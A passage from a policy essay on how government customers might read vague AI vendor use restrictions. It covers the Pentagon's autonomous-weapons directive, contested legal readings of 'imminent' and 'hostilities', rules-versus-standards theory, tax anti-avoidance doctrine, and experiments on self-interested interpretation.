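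The definitions are less help with software that is separate from the weapon. Suppose a language model at a headquarters reads intelligence reports and ranks people to strike, and an officer approves names and passes them to a drone crew. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the department's lawyer could argue that the model isn't one. If that failed, the lawyer could point out that ranking targets for an operator is a semi-autonomous function. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. For a company that sells language models, this gap in coverage probably matters more than how a drone is defined.

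### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate." The requirement concerns what the design allows, and a separate provision requires the people who use the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

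The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, calls it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. Its best examples are the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and the Patriot missile battery, defensive weapons that can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand. A rule that a person must approve every shot could get a ship's crew killed. The paper also warns that technology could soon make any fixed standard obsolete.

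They also distinguished judgment from control. Automation can improve judgment by freeing the operator from basic tasks, but an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends has control of the weapon and exercises "little, if any, judgment." This matters to vendors because that operator would satisfy a contract that requires "human approval" of each strike.

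The flexible term allows a great deal of autonomy. The 2018 paper describes the policy as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions." The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. On this view, human judgment can consist of deciding to release the weapon in a certain place for a certain time. The 2018 paper compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters with artillery fired at the same headquarters. The comparison is fair for a headquarters, but it becomes much harder to accept the more civilians there are in the area.

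Critics object that the word "appropriate" doesn't specify when human judgment becomes inadequate. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), cite accounts of Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10%. Mako and Al-Thani acknowledge that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones, so this is evidence about how the volume of targets affects human review, not about US practice. They recommend adding minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

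In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of human "judgment and control," but the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care." It argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap US forces against enemies who don't accept them, and that commanders remain accountable. A US Senate panel has approved a bill that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and write the review process into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

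The military case is convincing for shooting down missiles. It doesn't follow that the same loose word has to govern attacks on people.

### The review, the exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that it will stop or ask for input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that department lawyers have reviewed its legality. The working group that advises them may include only federal employees and members of the military.

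A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ." If a weapon's software changes every few weeks, someone in the department will have to decide fairly often what "substantially" means.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, three groups are exempt:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
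- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets," meaning equipment and not people. This wording is much more precise than "appropriate," and it shows that the department can write fairly definite limits on autonomous fire when it wants to. But a lawyer could still argue that a crewed speedboat is materiel.

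The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need," which the directive does not define. The waiver does not cover the basic requirement of appropriate human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver "issued under" the directive. That wording may leave a gap, because a lawyer could argue that a waiver from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board was not issued under the directive.

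Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons, if any, have gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, quotes a 2019 congressional report that no weapon was known to have been reviewed. An official asked about this at a January 2023 briefing would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps the department had built nothing that needed review, or every candidate was exempt. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

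### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hegseth in a letter that month how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

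The deadline passed on September 3. The department had not publicly released a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Meanwhile, the pressure to field these weapons has grown. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and its planners want it operating by October 1, 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

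### Definitions that no weapon meets

The American directive defines autonomous weapons in a way that covers real weapons, and permits them on conditions. The United Kingdom promised not to build autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the promise did not restrict what it could build.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, a manual on drones published in 2017, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed predefined rules was "automated." The ministry said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It added that such systems did not exist and probably would not "for many years, if at all." The Pentagon treats a Phalanx gun in its automatic mode as autonomous, but under the British definition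 it would probably have counted as automated.

The ministry had reason to draw the distinction, because manufacturers call all sorts of products autonomous and militaries sensibly care about predictability. But Article 36, a British campaign group, objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that no technology would meet the definition for the foreseeable future. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, Watts added that it differed from the definitions many other states used. The ministry has since withdrawn the manual and adopted a flexible standard. Its newer rules call for "appropriate human oversight," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

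*China's position on autonomous weapons* lists the five parts of the definition China gave in an April 2018 paper: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, killing regardless of conditions or targets, and the ability to learn and expand its own functions. A weapon must meet all five to fall under the definition, so an engineer could exclude one by adding an off switch. The law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so a ban on weapons that meet this definition would add little.

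A few days after the paper came out, Chinese diplomats called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but "stressed that [the ban] is limited to use only," according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. China has since applied its list to weapons it calls unacceptable. That position is easier to defend because a state may want to ban the worst weapons and regulate the rest.

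A vendor can make the same mistake unintentionally. If it forbids weapons that operate "with no human involvement," the customer can argue that its weapon is allowed because a technician switched it on. Every extra condition in a definition, including words such as "fully" and "entire," gives the customer another way to argue that the definition doesn't cover its weapon.

### "Imminent"

The directive requires users of these weapons to follow the law of war, and an "all lawful uses" clause sets no limits beyond the law. Both therefore depend on how the executive branch's lawyers interpret the legal limits on force.

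In November 2011 the Justice Department prepared a white paper on when the government could kill a US citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied group. US drones had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric, in Yemen that September. The department set three conditions. A high-level official had to determine that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack on the United States, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to comply with the law of war.

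The department then explained that "imminent" did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. It reasoned that al-Qaeda planned attacks continually and in secret, so the government might not learn of a plot in time and might get only one chance to strike the planner. If a leader had "recently" taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and no evidence suggested that he had given them up, his role in the group's continuing campaign supported a finding that he still posed one.

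This argument addresses a real problem, since a government that waits for the day of the attack may be too late. But as soon as NBC News published the paper in 2013, civil liberties lawyers objected that this reading of "imminent" no longer requires an attack to be close in time. The reading is also partly circular, because it uses "imminent threat" to explain what an imminent threat is, and the paper leaves "recently" undefined. Since the paper covered only senior operational leaders, whose job is planning attacks, the imminence condition would probably have spared few people. A vendor who allows an exception for "imminent threats" should expect a defense customer's lawyers to know this reading.

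### "Hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end US forces' involvement in "hostilities" that Congress has not authorized, plus up to 30 more to withdraw safely. The United States began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011. When the 60 days ran out in May, Congress had not authorized the operation, and US forces were still supporting the NATO campaign with refueling, surveillance and some strikes, including drone strikes.

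Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate in June that the Libya mission did not amount to "hostilities." He argued that Congress had left the word undefined, and that since 1975 the executive branch had associated it with active exchanges of fire between US and enemy units. He said the mission and its means were limited, Americans faced little danger, and the risk of escalation was low. No US ground troops were in combat, and there were no US casualties. Koh's point that Congress had been thinking of another Vietnam was reasonable too.

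But bombing another country's army is hostilities in ordinary English. The drafting history also weighs against Koh's reading, because the House committee chose "hostilities" in 1973 as a somewhat broader term than "armed conflict." According to press reports at the time, the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel had both advised that the operation counted as hostilities. President Obama adopted the view of Koh and the White House counsel. So a customer with several lawyers may be able to choose among their readings, and only the reading it acts on matters to a vendor.

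### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. Further strikes had killed more than 100 by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations, and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. A classified Office of Legal Counsel opinion supported the strikes. People familiar with it told reporters that it treated the cartels as armed groups that use drug profits to pay for violence, which would make the cargo a lawful military target.

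The administration's argument starts from the facts that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and that some cartels are heavily armed and control territory. In an armed conflict, killing enemy fighters is lawful and needs no trial. Most outside specialists in the law of war who commented rejected the premise that an armed conflict existed. They replied that selling drugs is a crime but not an armed attack, and that an armed conflict with a private group requires sustained fighting with an organized force. The crews had not fired on anyone. For decades the Coast Guard had stopped such boats and arrested the people on them.

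As the 60-day limit approached that November, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not "hostilities" either. The military was attacking largely with drones, from too far away for the targeted crews to endanger any American. This extends Koh's reasoning. If hostilities require danger to US personnel, a president could fight indefinitely with autonomous or other uncrewed weapons without ever triggering the 60-day limit.

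The administration thus held that it was in an armed conflict, which allowed it to kill the crews, but not in hostilities, which would have required it to stop. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because the two terms come from different bodies of law with different purposes. But they show how a customer can read a permission broadly and a neighboring restriction narrowly when the two use different terms.

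### Policy that the customer can rewrite

Courts have mostly declined to rule on the use of force, whereas in the surveillance cases the agencies had to persuade a court, even if it usually heard only from them. Judges John Bates and Reggie Walton, who both rebuked NSA while serving on the surveillance court, each dismissed a use-of-force case as a district judge without deciding whether the government's position was lawful. Bates dismissed a suit by al-Awlaki's father in 2010, before the strike, and Walton dismissed one by members of Congress over Libya in 2011.

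The rules on autonomy are also easier to change than the surveillance statutes. NSA's lawyers had to stretch the meaning of "relevant" because only Congress could replace the word. The Pentagon could delete the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" on its own, and a 2023 law would require it only to notify the defense committees of the change within 30 days and explain why. The law of war would still apply, but the United States maintains that this law does not separately require human control.

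A contract that forbids autonomous weapons "except as law and policy allow" therefore restricts the customer less than a similar clause on surveillance would. A vendor could guard against later changes to the 2023 directive by attaching the current text to the contract as an annex, but the contract would still require only "appropriate" judgment, as approved by three of the customer's own officials.

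## What legal theory says about bright lines, standards and deliberate avoidance

Legal theorists call a bright-line term, such as "no more than 1,000 people," a rule. They have argued for decades about when a rule works better than a standard, such as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment." Most of them assume that a neutral court will make the final decision about what a term means, and much of their advice changes when the customer makes that decision instead.

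### Deciding early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A lawmaker decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because everyone subject to one has to predict what it will mean, and a judge later has to decide how it applies to what they did. If many people will apply the same limit many times, a rule usually takes less work overall, since the drafter defines the limit only once.

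Kaplow also expected people to follow a rule more closely when they can find out how it applies to them with little effort or expense. An intelligence analyst working at midnight can check a limit of 1,000 without calling a lawyer. If the contract instead requires "appropriate safeguards", the analyst will probably do whatever the office's lawyers last approved.

Kaplow recognized that who makes a decision is a separate question from when it is made. A contract that postpones a decision with a word like "appropriate" still has to name someone to make it.

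Rules have a drawback too, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy the diners. The ban keeps out a sleeping guide dog, which would annoy nobody, and lets in a screaming toddler, so it covers both too much and too little for its purpose. The owner could tell the staff to ignore the ban whenever it doesn't serve that purpose, but then the staff would be following their own opinion of what the purpose requires instead of a rule. Schauer thought the errors were sometimes worth accepting, because a rule takes a decision away from people whom its author doesn't trust to make it. A vendor that expects customers to read its policy hostilely has the same reason to want a rule.

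### A million people in one afternoon

Suppose a contract forbids the customer to use a model to profile more than 1,000 people per query. This rule covers too much, because an emergency agency could not ask which of 5,000 people in a flood zone will need medical help to evacuate. It also covers far too little, because the customer can profile 1,000,998 people without breaking it by running 1,002 queries on 999 people each. A script that sends a query every ten seconds would finish in under three hours.

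The vendor could replace the per-query limit with a limit of 1,000 people in any 30 days. That holds the customer to roughly 12,000 people a year, so profiling a million would take more than 80 years. But the customer can still argue that each of its offices has a separate allowance. It could also ask the model to write a profiling program, run the program on its own computers, and say that the model never profiled anyone. The vendor can forbid these workarounds too, but only if it anticipates them.

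### Paying at signing or paying in court

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies the argument about timing to contracts. The parties pay some costs at the "front end," when they try to foresee problems, bargain and draft, and others at the "back end," when they litigate. More precise terms shift some of the cost from the back end to the front end, and vaguer terms do the reverse.

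Their basic example compares a promise to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a promise to deliver one of "merchantable quality." In a dispute over the first promise, the court only has to decide whose measurement to accept, while a dispute over the second also requires it to decide whether weight matters at all, and how much relative to the widget's other qualities. This fits the definition in *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas, 2023), which calls a term vague to the extent that the person interpreting it has to supply its content.

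Leaving a term vague can save money, because the parties litigate only if they have a dispute, and only about what actually happened. In a 1978 case that Scott and Triantis discuss, the brewer Falstaff had bought a rival's brand and promised to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's results with those of two similar brewers. The parties had never needed to agree on that comparison in advance. Businesses evidently find such terms useful. Of 24,965 contracts in a research database, 53% contained the word "reasonable" and 17% contained "best efforts."

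Precise terms can also fail when circumstances change. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation made the published price diverge from the market price, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "or any other appropriate index" after the named index. A use restriction tied to a named statute or directive runs the same risk.

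Scott and Triantis argue that a vague contract term can also be harder to game. A party that cannot predict which facts a court will examine may do best by performing the contract. It also has less reason to doctor a piece of evidence, since the court may never look at it. Similarly, baseball teams have extensive statistics on their players but seldom pay them by the home run, because a player would then swing for one when the team needed something else. Bonuses for making the All-Star team are harder to game.

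A party could do very little and later propose a flattering test of its own performance. Scott and Triantis answer this concern by saying that the other side will propose a test too, and that there is no reason to expect the party that made the promise to win more often.

### When the customer is the judge

That answer depends on the quality of the court. Scott and Triantis considered who should choose the test of performance. The parties know the most after the facts emerge, but by then each wants the test that favors it. So either the parties should choose the test together at signing, or an unbiased court should choose it later. Their reasoning rules out letting a customer interpret its own restriction after signing.

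Who has the authority to interpret a policy also affects who bears the uncertainty. A vague term deters gaming because the party that agreed to it cannot tell how someone else will read it. If the customer's own lawyers will interpret the term, the customer can ask them what it means, while the vendor has to guess.

A neutral judge who cannot see the facts is not much better. In another of Scott and Triantis's examples, a seller can save $200 by giving a widget an ordinary veneer instead of the premium one it promised, but it owes $400 if a court finds it in breach. Suppose the court finds against a cheating seller 75% of the time and mistakenly finds against an honest one 25% of the time. Cheating then carries an expected liability of $300 and honesty one of $100. The $200 difference just matches the savings from cheating, so any better accuracy would make honesty pay. In general, a term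 deters a breach when

(b − c) × L > K

where b is the chance that a court finds against a party that broke the contract, c is the chance that it finds against one that complied, L is the liability and K is the cost of complying.

On a closed network, b and c are likely to be close, because the court will hear much the same evidence whatever the customer did. If b is 5% and c is 4%, the liability would have to exceed $20,000 to protect the same $200 promise, and if b and c are equal, no liability would be large enough to protect it.

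Precise wording does not solve this problem, because a court cannot count the people in queries it cannot see. But it helps people inside the agency who have access to the queries. An auditor can check a log against a numerical limit without first deciding what "appropriate" means, and an employee who objects can cite that limit.

The contract could also settle what happens when evidence is missing. Scott and Triantis describe a presumption from shipping law. If a shipper hands over goods in good condition and receives them damaged from the last of several carriers, the court presumes that the last carrier damaged them unless that carrier proves otherwise. One justification is that the carrier knows more about what happened. A contract might similarly presume a breach if the customer refuses to produce usage logs. An intelligence agency would probably resist such a term, and might have honest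 security reasons.

Thomas objects more broadly that the usual theory, in which the parties minimize their combined costs, doesn't match how people negotiate, because they withhold information and each side tries to minimize its own costs. The first question in Thomas's *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023) is therefore whether a vague term would give the drafter a material strategic advantage. If so, the paper recommends vagueness. A customer that expects to interpret the contract itself would answer yes. The next question is whether a precise term would reveal confidential information, which is a real concern for an agency that doesn't want to list its methods in a contract. A government customer can therefore have both good and bad reasons to prefer soft wording, and the vendor may be unable to tell which apply.

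If neither of those questions settles the matter, the next question in the tree is whether the other side could get around a precise term. If it could, the recommendation is a vague term, with precise illustrations where the remaining questions favor precision. This is sensible advice for parties that can go to court. But if the customer interprets the term, it will decide what the vague part means, and the illustrations may be the only thing that constrains the customer.

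Examples can also narrow the general phrase they illustrate, because courts tend to read the phrase in light of them. A Missouri lease let a landlord evict tenants "for good cause" and listed causes such as unpaid rent and serious damage. In 1984 an appeals court held that keeping a dog was not good cause, even though the lease prohibited it. The usual precaution is to write that the general phrase "includes but is not limited to" the examples.

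### Tax law's answer

Tax lawyers have more experience with deliberate avoidance than almost anyone, because a gap in the tax code is worth money to whoever finds it. The usual argument favors rules for common situations and standards for rare ones, where writing a rule isn't worth the trouble. *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), by the tax scholar David Weisbach, explains why avoidance upsets this argument. If a simple tax rule accidentally leaves some odd transaction untaxed, advisers will sell the transaction to everyone and it will stop being rare. A lawmaker that relies on rules alone must therefore write detailed provisions for deals nobody has done yet, while a standard aimed at abuse lets the basic rules stay simple. The 999-person query illustrates this, since nobody would have had a reason to run one before the contract set the limit at 1,000.

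US tax law now combines bright lines with standards. A 1995 Treasury regulation lets the government recast a partnership deal if one of its principal purposes was to reduce taxes substantially in a way inconsistent with the intent of the partnership rules. In 2010 Congress wrote the courts' economic substance doctrine into statute. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

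An anti-avoidance clause gives a contract this structure. The vendor would keep the limit of 1,000 people and add that queries count together if the customer split them to stay under it. Ordinary users would still have a number to plan around, and the customer with the script would be in breach.

A clause that depends only on why the customer divided its queries, though, has the same weakness as a ban on "intentional" surveillance, because the customer can describe the queries as 1,002 separate investigations. The 2010 statute reduces that weakness by testing effects as well as motives, and a transaction must pass both tests. A contract could likewise ignore any division of queries that had no practical effect except on the count.

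The clause should also let only the AI provider look past a rule's wording to its purpose. In tax law, the government can look past the form of a transaction to its substance, but taxpayers generally cannot disown a form they chose. Without a similar limit, the customer could run one query on 50,000 people and argue that it was allowed because the rule was meant to stop abuse and the query was not abusive.

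Critics of anti-abuse standards complain that nobody can predict how they will apply. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, describes tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but ignore the tax statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which produces inconsistency and confusion. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the New York University Law Review, argues more optimistically that over a century of court opinions, taken together, show where legal planning turns into abuse. That is a fair reply in tax, but AI contracts have no comparable body of decisions. A cautious customer might spend years avoiding legitimate uses near the limit before anyone learned what an anti-abuse clause covered.

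Anti-avoidance rules also depend on a neutral court, which seems a more serious problem. Tax officials can audit a taxpayer and demand records, and an independent judge decides disputes. A vendor selling to an agency often lacks both safeguards in practice, so an anti-avoidance clause adds little protection unless someone other than the agency's own lawyers can apply it.

### What doubt costs the developer

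Ambiguity can protect the customer even when a fair court stands ready to hear the case. Suppose a developer believes that its customer is breaching a restriction and is considering whether to terminate the contract. Stopping the breach is worth V to the developer. If it terminates and a court later decides that it had no right to, it must pay damages of D. Its chance of winning is p. The expected value of terminating is then

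pV − (1 − p)D

If doing nothing is worth zero, the developer should terminate only when p > D/(V + D).

Suppose, for illustration, that D is $200 million and V is $100 million. The developer then needs better than a two-thirds chance of winning. If the wording is clear enough to give it a 90% chance, terminating gains it $70 million on average. If the wording gives it only a 50% chance, terminating loses $50 million on average, so the developer does nothing. With these figures, the customer's lawyers can deter termination with a reading that has only a one-third chance of winning.

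The developer's chance of winning depends on the evidence as well as the wording. If it has a 90% chance of persuading the court that the restriction covers the use, but only a 60% chance of proving that the use took place, its overall chance is 54%, which is below the threshold despite the excellent drafting.

Reducing D can help as much as improving the wording. If the contract capped damages for a mistaken termination at $50 million, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-third. A right to suspend service during a good-faith dispute without owing damages would also lower the threshold.

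But a powerful customer can retaliate even if the developer wins in court. If retaliation costs the developer R either way, the threshold becomes (D + R)/(V + D). With the original figures, a $50 million loss from retaliation raises the threshold to 83%. At $100 million, the developer gains nothing by terminating even if it is certain to win. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over terms, which shows why a developer might include R in the calculation.

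The model is crude because it leaves out settlement, which is how many disputes end, and assumes that the developer gains V only if the court agrees with it. A developer that wants to stop the use regardless of how a court would classify it gains V either way, so it needs p > 1 − V/D, or 50% with the original figures. Developers that object strongly to a use should therefore be somewhat harder to deter than the basic calculation suggests.

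### When a standard is the better choice

The best argument for standards is that they can cover uses nobody foresaw. Suppose a contract bans processing phone, location and browsing records, and a later model can work out where people live from the backgrounds of their photographs. Photographs are not on the list, but a ban on "profiling people without individual suspicion" would at least give the vendor an argument. Scott and Triantis conclude that vague terms suit situations in which the right test depends heavily on future events. The uses of a fast-changing technology fit that description well.

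They add, however, that a standard guides behavior best if most of the uncertainty has cleared up by the time the party has to act. If the party must commit earlier, a court's hindsight can be a disadvantage. A customer deploying a new capability will often have to commit early, so a vague restriction works better if the customer can ask someone in advance whether a use is allowed.

Who applies the standard matters even more. A vague policy may work well for a vendor that hosts its own model, monitors how ordinary businesses use it and can suspend any account under its own terms. That vendor sees the facts, makes the first decision and loses little if one customer leaves. When an agency runs the model on a classified network, the agency sees the facts and makes the first decision, and the vendor has much more to lose if the agency leaves. In that case, a standard is worth having if an outsider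 with access to the facts will apply it. Otherwise, the vendor should prohibit the uses it fears most in bright-line terms and treat any standard that backs them up as a weak supplement.

For such a customer, the vendor may do better with a rule that is deliberately too broad, granting exceptions on request. The agency planning for the flood would have to ask before profiling 5,000 people, and the vendor would learn something about the use from the request. The drawbacks are delay and the case-by-case negotiation that the Pentagon complained about in its dispute with Anthropic.

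## What experiments show about self-interested readers

A vague term can restrain a party that cannot predict how a court will read it, as Scott and Triantis expected, but it can also give people an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Experiments have found both effects. The participants included finance chiefs, law students, judges and people queuing at a concession stand in a park, but no national-security lawyers, and none read an acceptable use policy. The results are therefore better evidence of which way a customer's lawyers might lean when they interpret a policy than of how strongly they would lean.

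### Vagueness as an excuse

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (2023), Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema paid 1,620 Americans to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light and over a finish line. Each person started with 20 points, worth £1.00, and lost one point per second. The instructions stated that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green," and the light took 12 seconds to change. Participants knew that nobody would punish them for going early, so waiting only cost them money.

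About 200 people did each version of the task. When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of them waited for green, compared with 39% when it turned yellow after nine seconds. The share who moved before the nine-second mark did not change, so the whole drop came from people who left on yellow. They gained at most three points, or 15 pence, by not waiting for green.

The rule mentioned only green, so strictly the yellow light should have made no difference, but participants used it as an excuse anyway. This is a little worrying for drafters because it suggests that even a clear sentence can lose force when the facts look unusual. But the experiment is an imperfect test of vague drafting, because the researchers changed the situation and left the rule alone.

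Other participants watched a recording of an earlier player. Without the yellow light, compliance fell to 47% if that player had run the red light immediately, and to 39% if the player had left after nine seconds. Watching someone obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. The yellow light and a bad example together lowered compliance about as much as either did alone. In the version with the lowest compliance, 31% still waited for green. Molleman and colleagues infer that some people comply until they have a convenient justification not to, and that one justification is enough.

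The researchers also asked another 1,606 people how socially appropriate each choice was, on a scale from 1 to 4. Leaving after nine seconds scored 1.8 on average when the light was still red and 2.5 when it was yellow. Employees who object are one of the few checks on a closed network, and a similar change inside an agency would weaken that check, because someone who would report a colleague for a clear breach may say nothing about a debatable one.

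The sums were tiny, though, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. An analyst who thinks a search could prevent an attack has a much stronger reason to bend a rule, but also more to lose if someone finds out.

### Vagueness as a restraint

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found nearly the opposite among chief financial officers. In two experiments, the officers were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company, under a less precise accounting standard than under a more precise one. They also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard.

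Precise rules could encourage aggressive reporting. Suppose an accounting rule lets a company keep leased equipment off its balance sheet if the lease covers less than 75% of the equipment's useful life. As with the 999-person query, the company can stay just under the limit by signing a lease for 74%, then point to the rule. If the standard instead asks whether the company has in substance bought the equipment, the finance chief has to defend a judgment that an auditor may disagree with.

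### Whether review explains the difference

The obvious explanation for the conflict is that finance chiefs expect someone to check their work. Outside auditors examine a public company's accounts, and regulators or shareholders may challenge them. The people at the traffic light knew they would face no consequences. If this explanation is right, a vague term makes readers more cautious when they expect an independent review and less cautious when they don't.

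Agoglia and colleagues' own results only partly support the idea that vague terms work by making people fear a reviewer. They also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its financial reporting. A strong committee made officers less likely to report aggressively under the precise standard, but the committee's strength had no effect under the less precise one. If vague terms work through fear of a reviewer, a stronger committee should have made officers more careful under the less precise standard too.

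The explanation could still be right despite this result if worry about people outside the company had already made the officers as cautious as they were going to be. Or a vague standard may restrain people by making them think about what the transaction really is, regardless of who checks it later. We can't tell which is right by comparing the two studies, because they differ in too many other ways. One used experienced professionals and changed the wording of a standard, while the other used online workers and changed the color of a light. A better test would give similar people the same vague term and vary only whether an outsider will judge their reading.

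Colleagues' behavior may matter as much as review. In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that rules and standards affected compliance differently only when participants had information about social norms. An agency's lawyers always have such information because they know what their office approved last year. The traffic-light results suggest that if the office has approved loose readings, this will encourage more of them.

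The finding about precise standards may be the most useful one for a vendor, because a strong internal reviewer made a difference under those standards. Government agencies have internal reviewers, such as compliance offices and inspectors general, who may be more effective if the contract gives them a number to check. Vague terms seem to need the kind of outside scrutiny that finance chiefs ordinarily face.

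### Lawyers who set their preferences aside

A lawyer can also reach a permissive reading while sincerely trying to be neutral. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester, who read statutes and facts from real Supreme Court cases. In one case, a drug dealer had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the question was whether he had "used" a firearm, which carried a longer sentence. The students reported which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy, and they also had to set that preference aside and choose the reading that better fit the ordinary meaning of the text.

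Most of the students could not keep their policy preferences out of their reading of the text. One case turned on whether a seller of child pornography had to know that the person on the tape was a minor. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fit the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Across the four cases, each step on a four-point scale of policy preference moved a student's reading by about 0.53 points on another four-point scale. Asking students what the drafters had intended reduced the effect only slightly, to 0.48.

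When the researchers asked instead which reading "ordinary readers of English" would prefer, the effect fell to 0.21. In the pornography case, 37% of the government's strongest supporters and 40% of the defendant's now chose the government's reading. But the effect was still easy to see in a case about false statements to the government. Farnsworth and colleagues speculate that people project their own views onto judges and legislators, whom they look up to, but less onto readers they imagine as slightly duller than themselves.

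A contract could use this finding by saying that its words have the meaning an ordinary reader would give them. That would also make it harder for the customer to substitute a term of art, such as the Defense Department's old definition of "collected." But the students had no client, and a lawyer looking for a permissive reading can predict that ordinary readers would share it.

*Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, asked nearly 1,000 law students whether statutes were ambiguous. Students with strong policy preferences were much less likely to call a text ambiguous. Similarly, a customer's lawyer who gives a doubtful word a hostile reading may not see the doubt, rather than knowingly exploiting it, and so may never think to ask the vendor what the word means.

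These surveys measured students' preferences rather than assigning them, so in principle a student's reading of the statute could have shaped the preference instead of the reverse. Farnsworth and colleagues have a good answer, which is that the preferences stayed the same whichever question followed, while the strength of their link to the reading depended on the question. It is less clear how far the results apply to experienced lawyers. In earlier rounds, students at the end of their first year showed the same bias as students at the start, but experienced lawyers have had far more than a year of training.

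The evidence about judges is indirect. Farnsworth and colleagues examined Supreme Court justices' votes in criminal cases that divided the court, from 1953 to the early 2000s. Justices who usually sided with the government in constitutional cases also did so in cases about statutes and rules, with a correlation of 0.94. A theory of interpretation does not easily explain that pattern across such different texts, though preferences need not explain every vote. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a longstanding question about whether judges who cite dictionaries are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or trying to justify an outcome they prefer.

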